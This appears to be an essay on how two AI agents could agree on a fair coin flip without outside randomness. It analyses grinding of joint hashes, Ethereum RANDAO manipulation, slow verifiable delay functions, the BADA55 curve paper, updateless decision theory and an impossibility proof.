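The participant who proposed the joint hash expected designers to try this, perhaps by varying details that don't affect how their agents behave or by influencing which procedure their agents find obvious. The participant argued that both sides can do these things, and that both would rather have their agents settle on some procedure than never agree. The result would therefore remain pseudorandom, and the designers would have little reason to put effort into competing over it.

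This defence works if the designers finish at the same time, because B's designer then has no finished A to test drafts against. In that case grinding is a waste of effort, and neither designer needs to worry that the other is doing it.

Hashing works less well if B's designer can guess roughly what A looks like. Suppose the designer knows that A's text is one of m equally likely drafts. A given version of B gives purple against all m with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so finding one that does takes 2ᵐ attempts on average, which is about a thousand if m is 10 and about 10³⁰ if m is 100. But a version that usually wins is much easier to find. If m is 100, the best of a million versions would give purple against about 73 of the drafts. For the hash to be safe, A's text has to be hard to guess, with many more than a hundred plausible versions.

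If B's designer is known to have moved last, the defence fails. Even if both designers are equally good at grinding, only B's designer has read the other program's final text, and A's designer can't respond. In fight-or-relinquish, an A that knows this will fight, so each side gets 2 instead of an expected 5. B's designer is therefore worse off for being able to rig the bit, and would gain by giving up the last move if it could prove to A that it had done so.

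So preferring some procedure to none restrains a designer only while A's policy is still open. Once A's program accepts the joint hash, B's designer can rig it for a certain 10 or leave it fair for an expected 5, and rigging it takes about two hashes. In insist-or-yield, the same choice is between 3 and 2.5, and A has no reason to refuse even a rigged lottery.

The claim that the result remains pseudorandom can also be understood from A's point of view. Suppose A has a designer too, and thinks either designer is equally likely to have made the last change. A then gives green a probability of one half, even though one of the designers has certainly chosen the colour. But Samin assumed that A has no designer, so only B's side can grind.

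The same participant also made a more general argument against rigging. An agent should choose a procedure on its merits, as it would choose a pseudorandom generator, and not for the particular action it produces. Even an agent that can run the generator in advance shouldn't rig it, because rigging destroys the coordination that everybody wanted. This is a good argument to put to B's designer, particularly one who expects designers in the same position to reason the same way. If they all grind, agents like A will stop accepting hashes and everyone will go back to fighting. But A can't check whether the argument persuaded the designer, even by reading B's principles, because B may sincerely hold all the right ones even if its designer rigged the hash.

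A designer can also vary the procedure. "Hash the two programs and take a bit" doesn't specify which hash, which bit or whether the smaller program goes first. With three well-known hashes of 256 bits each and two possible orders, there are 1,536 procedures, and about half of them give purple. B's designer could leave B's text almost unchanged and build a B that finds the last bit a more obvious choice than the first. If A gives way to B, the designer gets the colour they want. If neither agent gives way, they compute different bits and choose different colours half the time.

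### Hashing a standard form

Spaces and comments are easy to deal with. Before hashing, each agent could delete all comments, reduce every run of spaces to one, rename the variables v1, v2, v3 and so on in order of appearance, and sort the functions by some fixed rule. B's designer could then no longer change the hash by changing only these details.

This repair is useful only if it removes nearly every free detail. If m yes-or-no choices remain after the clean-up, B's designer still has 2^m versions to try. The chance that at least one version gives purple is 3/4 with one remaining choice, 255/256 with three, and 65,535/65,536 with four.

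Such choices are easy to find. A programmer can write x + x or 2x, test two conditions in either order, or set a threshold at 0.1 or 0.1000001. A program can include a function that it never calls. The agents could agree to delete such functions, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever reach a given instruction. B's designer could also add a harmless fact to B's memory.

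The agents might instead ignore the text and hash what each program does. Two programs that behave alike would then count as the same input however their designers wrote them. To do this for arbitrary programs, the agents would need a general method for checking whether two programs behave alike, and no such method exists. If one did, we could use it to determine whether any program P eventually stops. We would compare a program that prints 0 with one that runs P, discards the result and then prints 0. These two programs behave alike exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program stops.

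If every program must finish within a fixed time, the agents can in principle compare behaviour by trying every input. A program that reads 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, which is too many to test. Testing a sample would be practical, but someone has to choose the sample, and that choice can affect the hash.

Even if the hash were computed from a perfect description of each program's behaviour, B's designer could change the hash without changing how B deals with A. The description would include B's responses to partners it will never meet and questions nobody will ask. For example, the designer could change what B would do if a partner proposed the best of seven flips.

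So the agents might hash only the behaviour that matters in this dispute. But every honest agent computes the bit and obeys it, so every honest pair would hash the same description, and the bit would no longer depend on either program. Each step in that direction also removes detail that made A hard to guess, which makes the lottery easier to rig for a designer who hasn't read A.

### Withheld values in Ethereum

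Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, also combines inputs from participants who may want to rig the result, and researchers have calculated how much those participants could gain. The network divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot, one participant, the proposer, may add a block of transactions and collect the rewards. The network chooses proposers at random, in proportion to the money they have deposited, called stake.

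The randomness comes from a running value called RANDAO. Each proposer signs the number of the current epoch with a private key, and the network hashes the signature and XORs the result into the running value. The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next.

A proposer can't try out different spellings, because each key has only one valid signature for each epoch. A standard form would ideally restrict programs in the same way. As Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) explain in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, the proposer can only publish its block or withhold it. Withholding the block leaves the running value unchanged and forfeits the reward. A proposer with the last slot of an epoch can therefore choose between two possible values. Control of the last two slots gives a choice of four, and control of the last k gives 2ᵏ.

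Alpturer and Weinberg computed the best possible strategy for a manipulator with any given share of the stake, assuming that everybody else is honest. The strategy has to balance the blocks lost now against the slots won later, including final slots that allow further manipulation. The last column below gives the gain relative to honest play:

| Share of stake | Share of slots under the best strategy | Gain |
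|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.188% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.678% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.452% | 4.8% |
| 45% | 48.492% | 7.8% |

These gains are far smaller than what B's designer gets by grinding. A participant with 10 per cent of the stake has the last slot only about one time in ten, and the last two about one time in a hundred. It also loses the reward for every block it withholds, and it is trying to win as many of 32 slots as it can, which is harder than steering one bit.

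Suppose RANDAO decided a single bit, and a manipulator was willing to lose any amount of rewards to control it. The manipulator would get the bit it wanted with probability 3/4 if it held only the last slot, and 15/16 if it held the last two. Averaged over the number of final slots it might hold, its chance would be about 52.7 per cent with a tenth of the stake and 55.8 per cent with a fifth. B's designer, by contrast, can make as many attempts as it wants in every flip, without penalty.

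In *Slot a la carte*, Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) consider a case closer to this one, in which participants foresee a lucrative slot and temporarily collude to win it through a series of manipulations. They call RANDAO seriously vulnerable. A forum post on the work, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, claims based on simulations that a large enough adversary could secure almost any future slot. Average gains like those in the table can therefore understate the danger when one outcome matters far more than the rest.

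The gain from manipulation also depends on the type of reward. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, reproduced the earlier figures and then varied the rewards. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the extra profit a proposer can make by choosing and ordering the transactions in a block.) In one of their models, a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks. A participant with 30 per cent of the stake gains a little over 10 per cent by manipulating in that model, compared with 4.8 per cent when every block is worth the same. They call these models stylised and note that profits from consecutive blocks are still weak on Ethereum.

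Their paper also tests two remedies. Longer epochs reduce the gain in every model they tried. A fine for missed blocks can remove nearly all of it if it is heaviest at the end of the epoch. In their example, the fine for missing the last slot is eight times the fine for missing the eighth from last. For participants with 5 to 10 per cent of the stake, a large enough fine makes honest play optimal to within a small margin. A separate proposal, *Unpredictable RANDAO*, would have a committee produce each value jointly. This would cut the manipulator's options from 2ᵏ to k + 1, or from eight to four with three final slots. Four options would still be enough to win a single-bit flip 15 times in 16.

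Fines are possible because everybody can see when a block is missing. Alpturer and Weinberg used the same fact to look for manipulators. Over roughly 125,000 epochs, proposers missed 0.95 per cent of their blocks, with no significant rise towards the end of an epoch. The gains in the table are therefore possible gains, and there is no sign in these data that anybody was making them. A has no similar record to check, because a discarded draft of B leaves no gap.

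### Making the hash slow

B's designer can grind because it learns the result of each draft almost immediately. *A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015) describes sloth, a hash that users can make as slow as they like but whose result anyone can check quickly. The paper uses sloth in unicorn, a scheme for producing public random numbers that nobody can contest. If A and B put their joined programs through a slow enough function, the designers have to finish their work before anyone can know the bit. Grumbach and Riemann give the equivalent rule for online lotteries, that nobody must be able to compute or even estimate the result while contributions are still open.

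The function has to be slow even for someone with many computers, so each step must use the result of the step before. Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch formally defined such functions in 2018 and called them verifiable delay functions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of randomness beacons, describes a version that works by repeated squaring. The user hashes the input to get a starting number, then squares it and keeps the remainder after division by a large number n, repeating the squaring and division T times in all. The user also produces a proof that lets others check the answer without redoing the work.

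With n = 1,003 and a starting number of 5, the sequence is 25, 625, 458, 137, 715 and so on. Reaching the thousandth term by repeated squaring takes a thousand squarings, and if n is large, there is no known way to skip ahead without knowing its factors. Someone who knows that 1,003 is 17 × 59 can skip ahead. The thousandth term is the remainder when 5 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is divided by n, and that person can use the factors to work out that 5⁸⁶⁴ leaves the same remainder. Computing the remainder from 5⁸⁶⁴ takes only 12 multiplications. If B's designer supplied n, the function would be slow for everyone except B's designer.

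### A deadline on Friday at noon

Suppose both designers may revise their programs until noon on Friday, and A's designer publishes A at nine that morning and doesn't change it after that. The agents will put the joined texts through a function that takes an ordinary computer 24 hours to compute. B's designer has a faster computer that can compute it in four hours.

B's designer reads A at nine and immediately starts running the computer on a first draft of B. The computer won't finish until one o'clock, an hour after the deadline, so the designer has to submit a draft without knowing which colour it gives. Trying a million drafts on a million such computers wouldn't help, because they would all finish at one o'clock too. A learns the result by noon on Saturday. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) makes the same point about unicorn, where even the last contributor can't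 predict the outcome if the delay is longer than the submission period.

In general, let T be the time the function takes on an ordinary computer, δ the speed advantage of B's designer, and w the time between the designer's first sight of A and the deadline. The designer can't finish a single evaluation if

T/δ > w.

In the example, T/δ is four hours and w is three hours. If A's designer had published at noon on Thursday, w would be 24 hours, and the function would have to take an ordinary computer more than six days.

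The protection disappears suddenly when this condition fails. Completing one evaluation raises the chance of purple to 3/4, because the designer can submit the tested draft if it gives purple and an untested one otherwise. Extra computers don't help if none of them can complete an evaluation, but once they can, ten working in parallel raise the chance above 99.9 per cent.

As with distant digits, the agents have to wait longer than the designer had, after adjusting for differences in speed. The improvement is that a designer can't evaluate a slow function sooner by using more computers, though it still can by using a faster one. According to Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, benchmarks suggest that specialised hardware can evaluate these functions 2 to 10 times as fast as a naive implementation. A cautious A would have to allow for a larger speedup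 than that, since it doesn't know what hardware B's designer has.

If both sides start at the same moment, the one with the faster computer also learns the result T(1 − 1/δ) earlier, which is 20 hours in the example. Someone in a financial market could trade on that knowledge, but B can't do much with it as long as A has checked in B's code that B will obey the bit either way.

Shang and Chen examine when it would be profitable to attack a public source of randomness in this way. Their illustrative figures are a threefold speed advantage and a rental price of 5 cents per second, so computing the result of a five-second function early costs about 8 cents. If knowing the result early is worth $10, the attack is profitable unless the function takes at least ten minutes. They conclude that many proposed delays of a few seconds are insecure. At the same prices, a function that takes a day costs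 $1,440 per draft, which would deter somebody seeking a small prize but probably not somebody with a large stake in the outcome, such as the permanent colour of a planet's sky.

Slow functions are not yet standard. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) considered verifiable delay functions impractical at the time because they needed a trusted party to set them up and their delay varied so much between types of hardware. In 2021, *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* reported that Ethereum's researchers planned to combine RANDAO with one. The RANDAO that Alpturer and colleagues analyse in October 2026 has no such delay, so a manipulator can still compute its options in advance. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut. Cryptographers are also looking for weaknesses in other designs, and *Implementation Study of Cost-Effective Verification for Pietrzak's Verifiable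 Delay Function* (2024) cites a cryptanalysis of one family of these, co-written by Wesolowski and published the same year.

Samin's agents have no deadline like Friday noon, so better functions wouldn't help them. B's designer may have had A's program for longer than A can wait, and could have run the function on as many drafts of B at once as it had computers.

People running a lottery can deal with this by adding new data at the last minute. Grumbach and Riemann describe a scheme in which the public sends in arbitrary data, such as posts on social networks, until a deadline. The organiser then immediately commits to a secret number, and a slow computation combines the two. The secret number stops the public from testing last-minute contributions. To stop the organiser from doing the same, at least one honest contribution has to arrive too late for the organiser to compute its effect before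 committing.

A has no source of unpredictability, so B's designer can predict any line A will add to its program just before noon and start the slow computation early with that line included. If A could add one unpredictable line at that point, it would be safe even if the rest of its program had been public for a year.

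## A rule with no input from either side: hashing the question

B's designer could grind the joint hash because B's text was one of its inputs. The last proposal in the discussion of Samin's question leaves both programs out of the hash. The agents find the simplest description of the question they need to settle, hash it and use the first bit as the coin flip.

If A and B run the same program and differ only in their goals, they will automatically choose the same wording, hash and labels, as long as they do so before consulting their goals. (If the program assigned 0 to "the colour I like", A would read a 0 as green and B as purple, and the world would split.) Samin's agents may have nothing in common, so they need a description that doesn't depend on how either of them works.

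Suppose the third world's description is a numbered list of settings, with only number 2, the type of particle, left blank. A language made for describing such worlds could state the question as "2". The SHA-256 hash of the character "2" begins 1101 in binary, and because the first bit is 1, the sky is purple.

Neither program is an input to this calculation, so B's designer can't change the result by adding spaces to B, planting facts in its memory or writing a million drafts. The hash of 2 will still begin 1101. There is no secret to steal, and neither side can gain by waiting to see what the other contributes. Every pair of agents facing this question would get a purple sky, whether B's designer wanted purple or green.

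A designer might still be able to choose the question. If a thousand worlds each have a planet whose sky is undecided, the designer can hash all the questions and have B take an interest in one that gives purple. Samin's puzzle avoids this by starting with a particular world. Two companies that used the rule regularly would have to watch for this kind of selection, because each could raise only the disputes it would win.

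### Which words, which hash, which colour

"Simplest" has no definite meaning until the agents fix a language. If the list of settings starts at 0 instead of 1, the open setting is number 1. If the language writes numbers in binary, setting 2 becomes 10. The agents also have to pick a hash. This table gives the first four bits and the resulting sky for SHA-256 and two older hashes:

| Description | SHA-256 | SHA-1 | MD5 |
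|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1101, purple | 1101, purple | 1100, purple |
| 10 | 0100, green | 1011, purple | 1101, purple |
| 1 | 0110, green | 0011, green | 1100, purple |

Six of the nine combinations give purple. If 0 stood for purple instead of green, six would give green.

Mathematicians call the length of an object's shortest description its Kolmogorov complexity. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. But the hash depends on the description's text, and the shortest descriptions in two languages can have nearly the same length and no characters in common. Also, no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case, so the agents would have to limit their search, and they would have to choose that limit too.

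The agents can at least avoid labeling the options 0 and 1. Each agent could hash a separate description of each option and choose the option with the smaller hash. This removes the need to decide whether green is 0, but someone still has to decide that the smaller hash wins.

### A million respectable procedures

*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) measures how much freedom choices like these leave. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, requires users to agree on a curve, and most take one from a published standard. If the publisher secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could look for such a curve and put it in the standard. The paper works out what this would take, and is written as if to advise the saboteur. As a harmless stand-in for the secret weakness, it counts a curve as weak if one of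 its coefficients, written in hexadecimal, contains the string BADA55.

Some elliptic-curve standards compute a curve's coefficient by hashing a published seed and call the result "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team objects that users can verify only the hash computation, so a curve would pass the check even if its publisher had not chosen the seed at random. The publisher can try many seeds and keep one that gives a coefficient it wants. Using 41 graphics cards, the team took seven hours to find a 256-bit curve with a coefficient that begins BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in four billion attempts.

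Other standards replace the free seed with a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number", a constant such as π or e that the publisher could not have invented. This is closer to hashing the question, because the input comes from outside. Bernstein and colleagues therefore varied the procedure, using only choices that they thought the public would accept:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Constant | 17, almost doubled by allowing reciprocals |
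| Where to start reading its digits, and how to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter | 9 |
| Input length and byte order | 12 |
| How to get one coefficient's seed from the other's | 8 |

These multiply to roughly 900,000. The group reports enumerating about a million (2²⁰) procedures in a few hours. The coefficient has 128 hexadecimal digits, so BADA55 could start in any of 123 places, and it appears with probability 123/16⁶, or about one in 136,000. A million procedures should therefore produce seven or eight such curves, and the group found several.

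The BADA55 Research Team published one curve as an improvement on those of Brainpool, a German consortium. It started from cos(1), on the grounds that existing standards already used e, π and sin(1). *New VPR curves* (BADA55 Research Team, 2015) records an objection from Johannes Merkle, a co-author of Brainpool's specification, that π and e were by far the most prominent constants and that cos(1) was "quite arbitrarily chosen". The group then published a second curve, which started from e and also contained the string BADA55.

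The second curve helped to show that Bernstein and colleagues had chosen the string beforehand. They admit that they could otherwise have generated a few curves, looked for an amusing string, and pretended it had been their target.

They also considered dropping the hash and taking the smallest coefficient that meets the security requirements, which resembles asking for the simplest description. They counted 294,912 defensible ways to do this, partly because "smallest" has more than one meaning. Even users who insist on the fastest secure curve might leave up to 960 candidates, and the group knew of no proposal that left only one. They did not claim that anyone had sabotaged a standard.

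B's designer has a much easier task than the saboteur. A bit has only two values, so the designer needs only two respectable procedures that give different results.

Honest agents can also diverge by accident. Bernstein and colleagues found that Brainpool's published procedure did not generate most of Brainpool's published curves. In the published procedure, the search returns to the first coefficient whenever an attempt at the second fails. The procedure that does produce the curves may try several values for the second coefficient before returning to the first. If A followed one procedure and B the other, their results would match only by luck, even though each could believe it was following the standard.

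### How far an obvious choice helps

Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. The most popular answer was Grand Central Terminal at noon. Focal points like this are now called Schelling points.

A Schelling point among colours wouldn't be fair, but A and B can look for one among procedures instead. SHA-256 stands out among hashes for reasons unrelated to skies, so an honest search for the most obvious procedure doesn't favour green or purple. The search might not be honest, though, because B's designer can build B so that a procedure that makes B win seems obvious to it.

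Merkle's objection shows how far obviousness can narrow the choice of procedure. Allowing only π and e would cut the constants from about 34 to 2 and the procedures from a million to about 60,000. Most people would agree on those two constants, but few would have a view on where to put a counter. If A finds ten of the remaining procedures equally natural, the probability that at least one gives purple is 1,023/1,024.

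A majority vote among procedures would be harder to rig. Suppose A lists 1,001 procedures and uses whichever colour most of them give. The winning margin will typically be around 25 votes. If B's designer can persuade A to add ten more procedures that all give purple, the chance of purple rises from 50 to about 62 per cent. With a hundred additions, it rises above 99.9 per cent. Voting helps here because the question stays the same, whereas it did nothing for the joint hash because every new draft of B changed all the votes. But it helps only if A is strict about which procedures it adds.

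A can also settle on a procedure without looking at B and never change it. In insist-or-yield, B's designer then does best to build a B that uses the same procedure, because B gets nothing from a clash. Over many questions, each side averages 2.5. B's designer can't steer the bit the procedure produces, even after reading A's source code. This protects only A, because B has to trust that whoever or whatever produced A didn't choose the procedure for the answer it gives. Samin assumes that A has no designer, so A may be satisfied, but B can't confirm this.

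### Knowing the result before agreeing

Hashing the question works less well in fight-or-relinquish, because an agent that knows it has lost would rather fight. A computer can hash a short text in about a microsecond, so either agent can find out whether it has lost before it agrees to anything.

Suppose A always obeys the hash, while B obeys only when the hash favours it. When the hash gives green, both fight and get 2. When it gives purple, B gets 10 and A gets 0. Over many questions, A averages 1 and B averages 6, although neither has manipulated the hash. A would do better to fight every time.

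The participant who proposed the joint hash thought that agents should choose a procedure on its merits and then follow it even when the verdict goes against them. The participant compared this to signing a contract, where the parties agree to terms that cover many situations before they know which will arise. The contract is a new program, separate from the programs that sign it, and it coordinates them because the same contract acts through each one.

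The same participant thought it made little difference whether B or B's designer did the rigging. An agent shouldn't adopt its opponent's program as a contract, because the opponent would then control the agent's action. A would make the same mistake by adopting a procedure that B's designer controls through B. This explains why A should want a rule like the hashed question, but not yet why an agent that has already computed an unwelcome hash should obey it.

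### Paying up on a settled digit

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning facts that now give it a reason to deviate. The standard test is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the agent nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

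The logical version replaces the coin with the kind of logical coin flip that *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes, such as the parity of the millionth digit of π. If the agent considers odd and even equally likely when it chooses its decision procedure, it should choose one that will make it pay even when it later has a proof that it lost the flip.

The hashed question puts A and B in this position. B lost, but it should relinquish because it would have agreed to the rule before hashing the question, when the rule was worth 5 and fighting was worth 2.

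Without a physical coin, the argument is less secure. After a real toss, one can say that the coin might have landed the other way, but the hash of 2 could never have begun with a 0. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* models two worlds. In one, the agent decides whether to pay $10. In the other, the predictor decides whether to give the agent $100, based on what the agent does in the first. The agent cares about both worlds equally, so it pays, for a total gain of $90. That equal concern is an assumption of the model, and a reply accepts it only as an assumption. An agent that cares only about the world with the true digit has no such reason to pay.

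Another LessWrong commenter argued that an agent could keep its money when it lost and still collect when it won. If the digit is favourable, Omega simulates the agent, which computes the digit, sees that it is favourable and agrees to pay, so Omega rewards it. If the digit is unfavourable, the agent computes that and refuses to pay. Whether this works depends on how Omega predicts, and *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* points out that the problem has to specify this. Omega could detect such an agent by showing the simulated agent a false digit. A can test B in a similar way. If B computes the bit by calling a hash function, A can run a copy of B in which that function returns the opposite bit, and see whether the copy still obeys.

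### When calculating first costs money

The participant who compared procedures to contracts also cited "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the variant, the predictor has a general understanding of how the agent decides but can't simulate it, while the agent can simulate the predictor. The agent runs the simulation, treats the contents of the closed box as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor understands agents of this kind well enough to leave the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, which is less than it would have got without the extra computing power.

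*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives formal versions in which both sides search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, a basic set of axioms for whole numbers, and can search proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the stronger standard axioms of set theory, but can search only proofs up to a certain length. If the agent has ZFC, it can prove that it takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. It concludes that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one. If the two sides swap systems, the agent can reproduce the predictor's entire search. It finds that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor has done, so it takes both. The predictor proves this in advance and leaves the $1,000,000 box empty. One commenter noted that the agent's axioms don't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so taking both boxes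 is arguably right.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this into a bargaining game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. A human writes 9, reasoning that an opponent running updateless decision theory will predict this and write 1. The opponent does, so it gets only $1 even though it is the better predictor.

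Agents that hash the question before deciding whether to honour the result make the same mistake as the agent with the boxes. Each can see from the other's code that it will fight if it loses, so they fight over every question and both get 2, when each could have averaged 5.

### Which earlier self to ask

The millionth digit of π also decides who controls the universe in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, by Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory. The digit is odd, so Omega has given an agent that wants paperclips control of a universe that could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it had been even, an agent that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap control before either knew the digit. Swapping would have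 given the paperclip agent a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

One reply was that the paperclip agent should keep everything, since both sides can compute the digit and the staples agent has nothing to offer. Dai asked what the paperclip agent would do if Omega described the arrangement before the agent could compute the digit, and let it rewrite itself. It would then seem right to become an agent that hands over control. But Dai also wondered how far to take this reasoning, and asked what deal one would have made without knowing that the first digit of π is odd, although hardly anyone would give up a universe because that digit might have been even.

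An updateless agent therefore has to consult an earlier state of knowledge that is neither too informed nor too ignorant. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the aim as being updateless enough to pay Omega, but not so ignorant of the problem's structure that one acts at random. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski (2017) proposed running a logical inductor for a short time and using its beliefs to choose a policy, which determines how the agent uses whatever it works out later. Under such a policy, the agent can compute a digit when it wants to bet on it, and pay Omega whatever the digit is. If the inductor runs too briefly, its beliefs may be poor and the policy terrible, but if it runs too long, it will already have worked out the digit. One question in the discussion of the post was whether there is a principled way to choose a point in between.

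Hashes make that choice easier than most facts do. A can know game theory, B's program and every step of SHA-256 without having hashed a particular text. It can then choose a policy for all questions of this type, and about half of the real ones will be decided in its favor. A doesn't have to imagine a world where the hash of 2 begins with a 0, but it must care how the policy performs on other questions.

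### Two agents with different pasts

Even if A and B are both updateless, their earlier selves may have disagreed about the odds. Suppose A's earlier self gave each colour a probability of 1/2, while B's earlier self, which had seen hashes of similar questions, gave purple only 1/10. In fight-or-relinquish, A's earlier self would have expected 5 from the lottery. B's earlier self would have expected only 1 and chosen to fight, so by its own standard B owes A nothing. If both had been optimistic about their own colour, they would have eagerly agreed to the lottery, though one of them would have been mistaken.

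The agents would not disagree if they started from the same prior, a standard set of probabilities for mathematical statements to be used before any calculation. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to define such a prior and reports an idea that seems to work for a variant of Dai's problem. But both agents would still have to adopt it, and priors that favour simple statements depend on the choice of language, just as the simplest description does.

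A more recent suggestion on LessWrong is that updateless agents should choose a joint policy, a plan covering everybody's actions, by scoring the candidates with a rule from social choice theory, which studies how to combine different people's preferences. They could use Nash's rule, which ranks a fair lottery above either colour in insist-or-yield. "Follow the hash" then wins if the agents judge it before computing the hash. Once they know that the hash gives purple, "follow the hash" means the same as "purple", which ties with green. The scoring rule therefore helps them only if they have already agreed on which state of knowledge to judge from.

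### An agent that always knew

B may have known the hash result from the start, because its designer could compute it first and store it in B's memory. B would then never have been in a position to agree to the lottery without knowing the result. One LessWrong reply to this kind of case is that something always evolves or builds an agent, and one can't in principle separate that work from thinking ahead. On this view, B inherits its designer's obligations, and the designer should have resolved, before hashing the question, to build a B that obeys the result.

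A can't read the designer, though, and B's behaviour is poor evidence of what the designer resolved. A designer who finds that the question gives purple can build a B that would relinquish if the hash had given green. This B passes when A tests it with the opposite bit, and the designer loses nothing because B will never actually have to relinquish. If the question gives green, the designer builds a B that refuses the lottery. In fight-or-relinquish, A then gets 0 on the questions it loses and 2 on the ones it should have won.

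## What the five schemes have in common: when one side can force the bit

B's designer could read A and then choose the colour under four of the five schemes. The exception was the hashed question, whose answer does not depend on either program. A short proof shows that any rule neither designer can control must not depend on either program. A second argument shows that if the agents exchange messages and toss coins as they go, one of them can force the result outright.

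### A bit computed from two programs

Let a stand for everything that determines what A does, including its program, its memory and whatever it observes, and let b stand for the same things in B. Neither agent has a source of randomness that the other can't foresee, so the bit is a function f(a, b), however elaborate the procedure is.

Suppose neither designer can change the bit by rewriting their own program after reading the other. B's designer can replace b with any other program b′ without effect, so f(a, b) = f(a, b′). A's designer can then replace a with any a′ without effect, so f(a, b′) = f(a′, b′). Together:

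f(a, b) = f(a, b′) = f(a′, b′).

These programs are arbitrary, so f gives the same bit for every pair, whatever the designers write.

A weak flip is no easier to achieve. If replacing b with b′ turns a purple sky green, the reverse replacement turns a green sky purple. So B's designer can use any influence over the bit to get purple.

A constant rule needn't favour anyone. Hashing the question gives every pair of programs the same colour for a given question, but about half of all questions come out green. If a rule makes the bit depend on the two programs, at least one designer can steer it.

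Samin's narrower puzzle leaves a gap because he assumed that A has no designer. Only the first equation then has to hold, and it allows the bit to depend on a, so the agents could hash A's program alone. If A's whole program were the character 1, its hash would begin 0110, and the sky would be green whatever B's designer wrote. B would have to trust that nobody had chosen A for its hash, though A is unwilling to place the same kind of trust in B.

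The proof shows only that a suitable b′ exists. To find it, B's designer must be able to evaluate f before B is final. In *Can agents coordinate on randomness without outside sources*, the respondent who proposed the uncomputed digits qualified the proposal with "depending upon computation models". If the designer has unlimited time and computing power, the digits can't produce a fair bit.

### Partners that refuse

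The equations assume that each agent will carry out the procedure with any partner, but an agent can refuse some of them. Call a pair acceptable if both programs go along with the procedure. B's designer can now replace b only with another program that A accepts, unless the designer is willing to lose the deal. Here is a small example with three possible programs on each side:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
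|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | green | green | no deal |
| a₂ | green | no deal | no deal |
| a₃ | no deal | no deal | purple |

If nobody can steer the bit, two acceptable pairs that share a program must give the same colour. The pair (a₂, b₁) shares b₁ with (a₁, b₁), which shares a₁ with (a₁, b₂), so all three must match, even though a₂ and b₂ would never deal with each other. The pair (a₃, b₃) shares no program with the others, so it can be purple. In general, f is constant on each connected group of acceptable pairs, but different groups can have different colours.

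Each program belongs to only one group, because any two acceptable pairs that contain it are connected. Letting the programs decide which group the agents end up in therefore doesn't produce a real draw. Anyone who reads a₁ knows that it will get green from every partner it deals with. If A's designer wants green, they can publish a₁, and B's designer must then choose between green and no deal. The designer who finishes first now has control, instead of the one who finishes last, as happened with the A that chooses green whatever B does. If the designers write at the same time, A's may pick a₁ while B's picks b₃, and the agents have no deal.

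Under the joint hash, every program that follows the rule accepts every other program that follows it, so all the pairs form a single group. The hashes differ between pairs, so one side can steer the bit.

### A conversation with nothing hidden

Suppose the agents can talk, and each can toss fresh coins that the other can't foresee. That is more than Samin allows them. They agree to exchange three messages of one bit each. A speaks, B replies and A speaks again, and they read the colour from this table:

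| A's opening | B's reply | A ends with 0 | A ends with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | purple | purple |
| 0 | 1 | green | purple |
| 1 | 0 | green | purple |
| 1 | 1 | green | green |

Four of the eight possible conversations end in green. If both agents toss a fair coin for every message, the flip is fair.

We can find out what a cheat could achieve by working backwards from the last message. A sends that message and will choose green in any row that contains it, so only the first row ends in purple. B knows this, so if A opened with 0, B replies 0 and gets purple. If A opened with 1, both of B's replies lead to green, so A opens with 1 to make the sky green.

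A didn't need to read B's program or predict B's coins. Its strategy works equally well whether B tosses fair coins or plays to win. B can't detect the cheating from the conversation, because an honest A might have sent the same messages.

B can cheat too, but less successfully. If A tosses its coins honestly, a B that always replies 0 gets purple whenever A opens with 0 and half the time when A opens with 1, or 3/4 of the time overall.

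The side that sends the last message doesn't always win. If the rule ignored the third message and gave purple whenever the first two matched, B would win by repeating A's first message.

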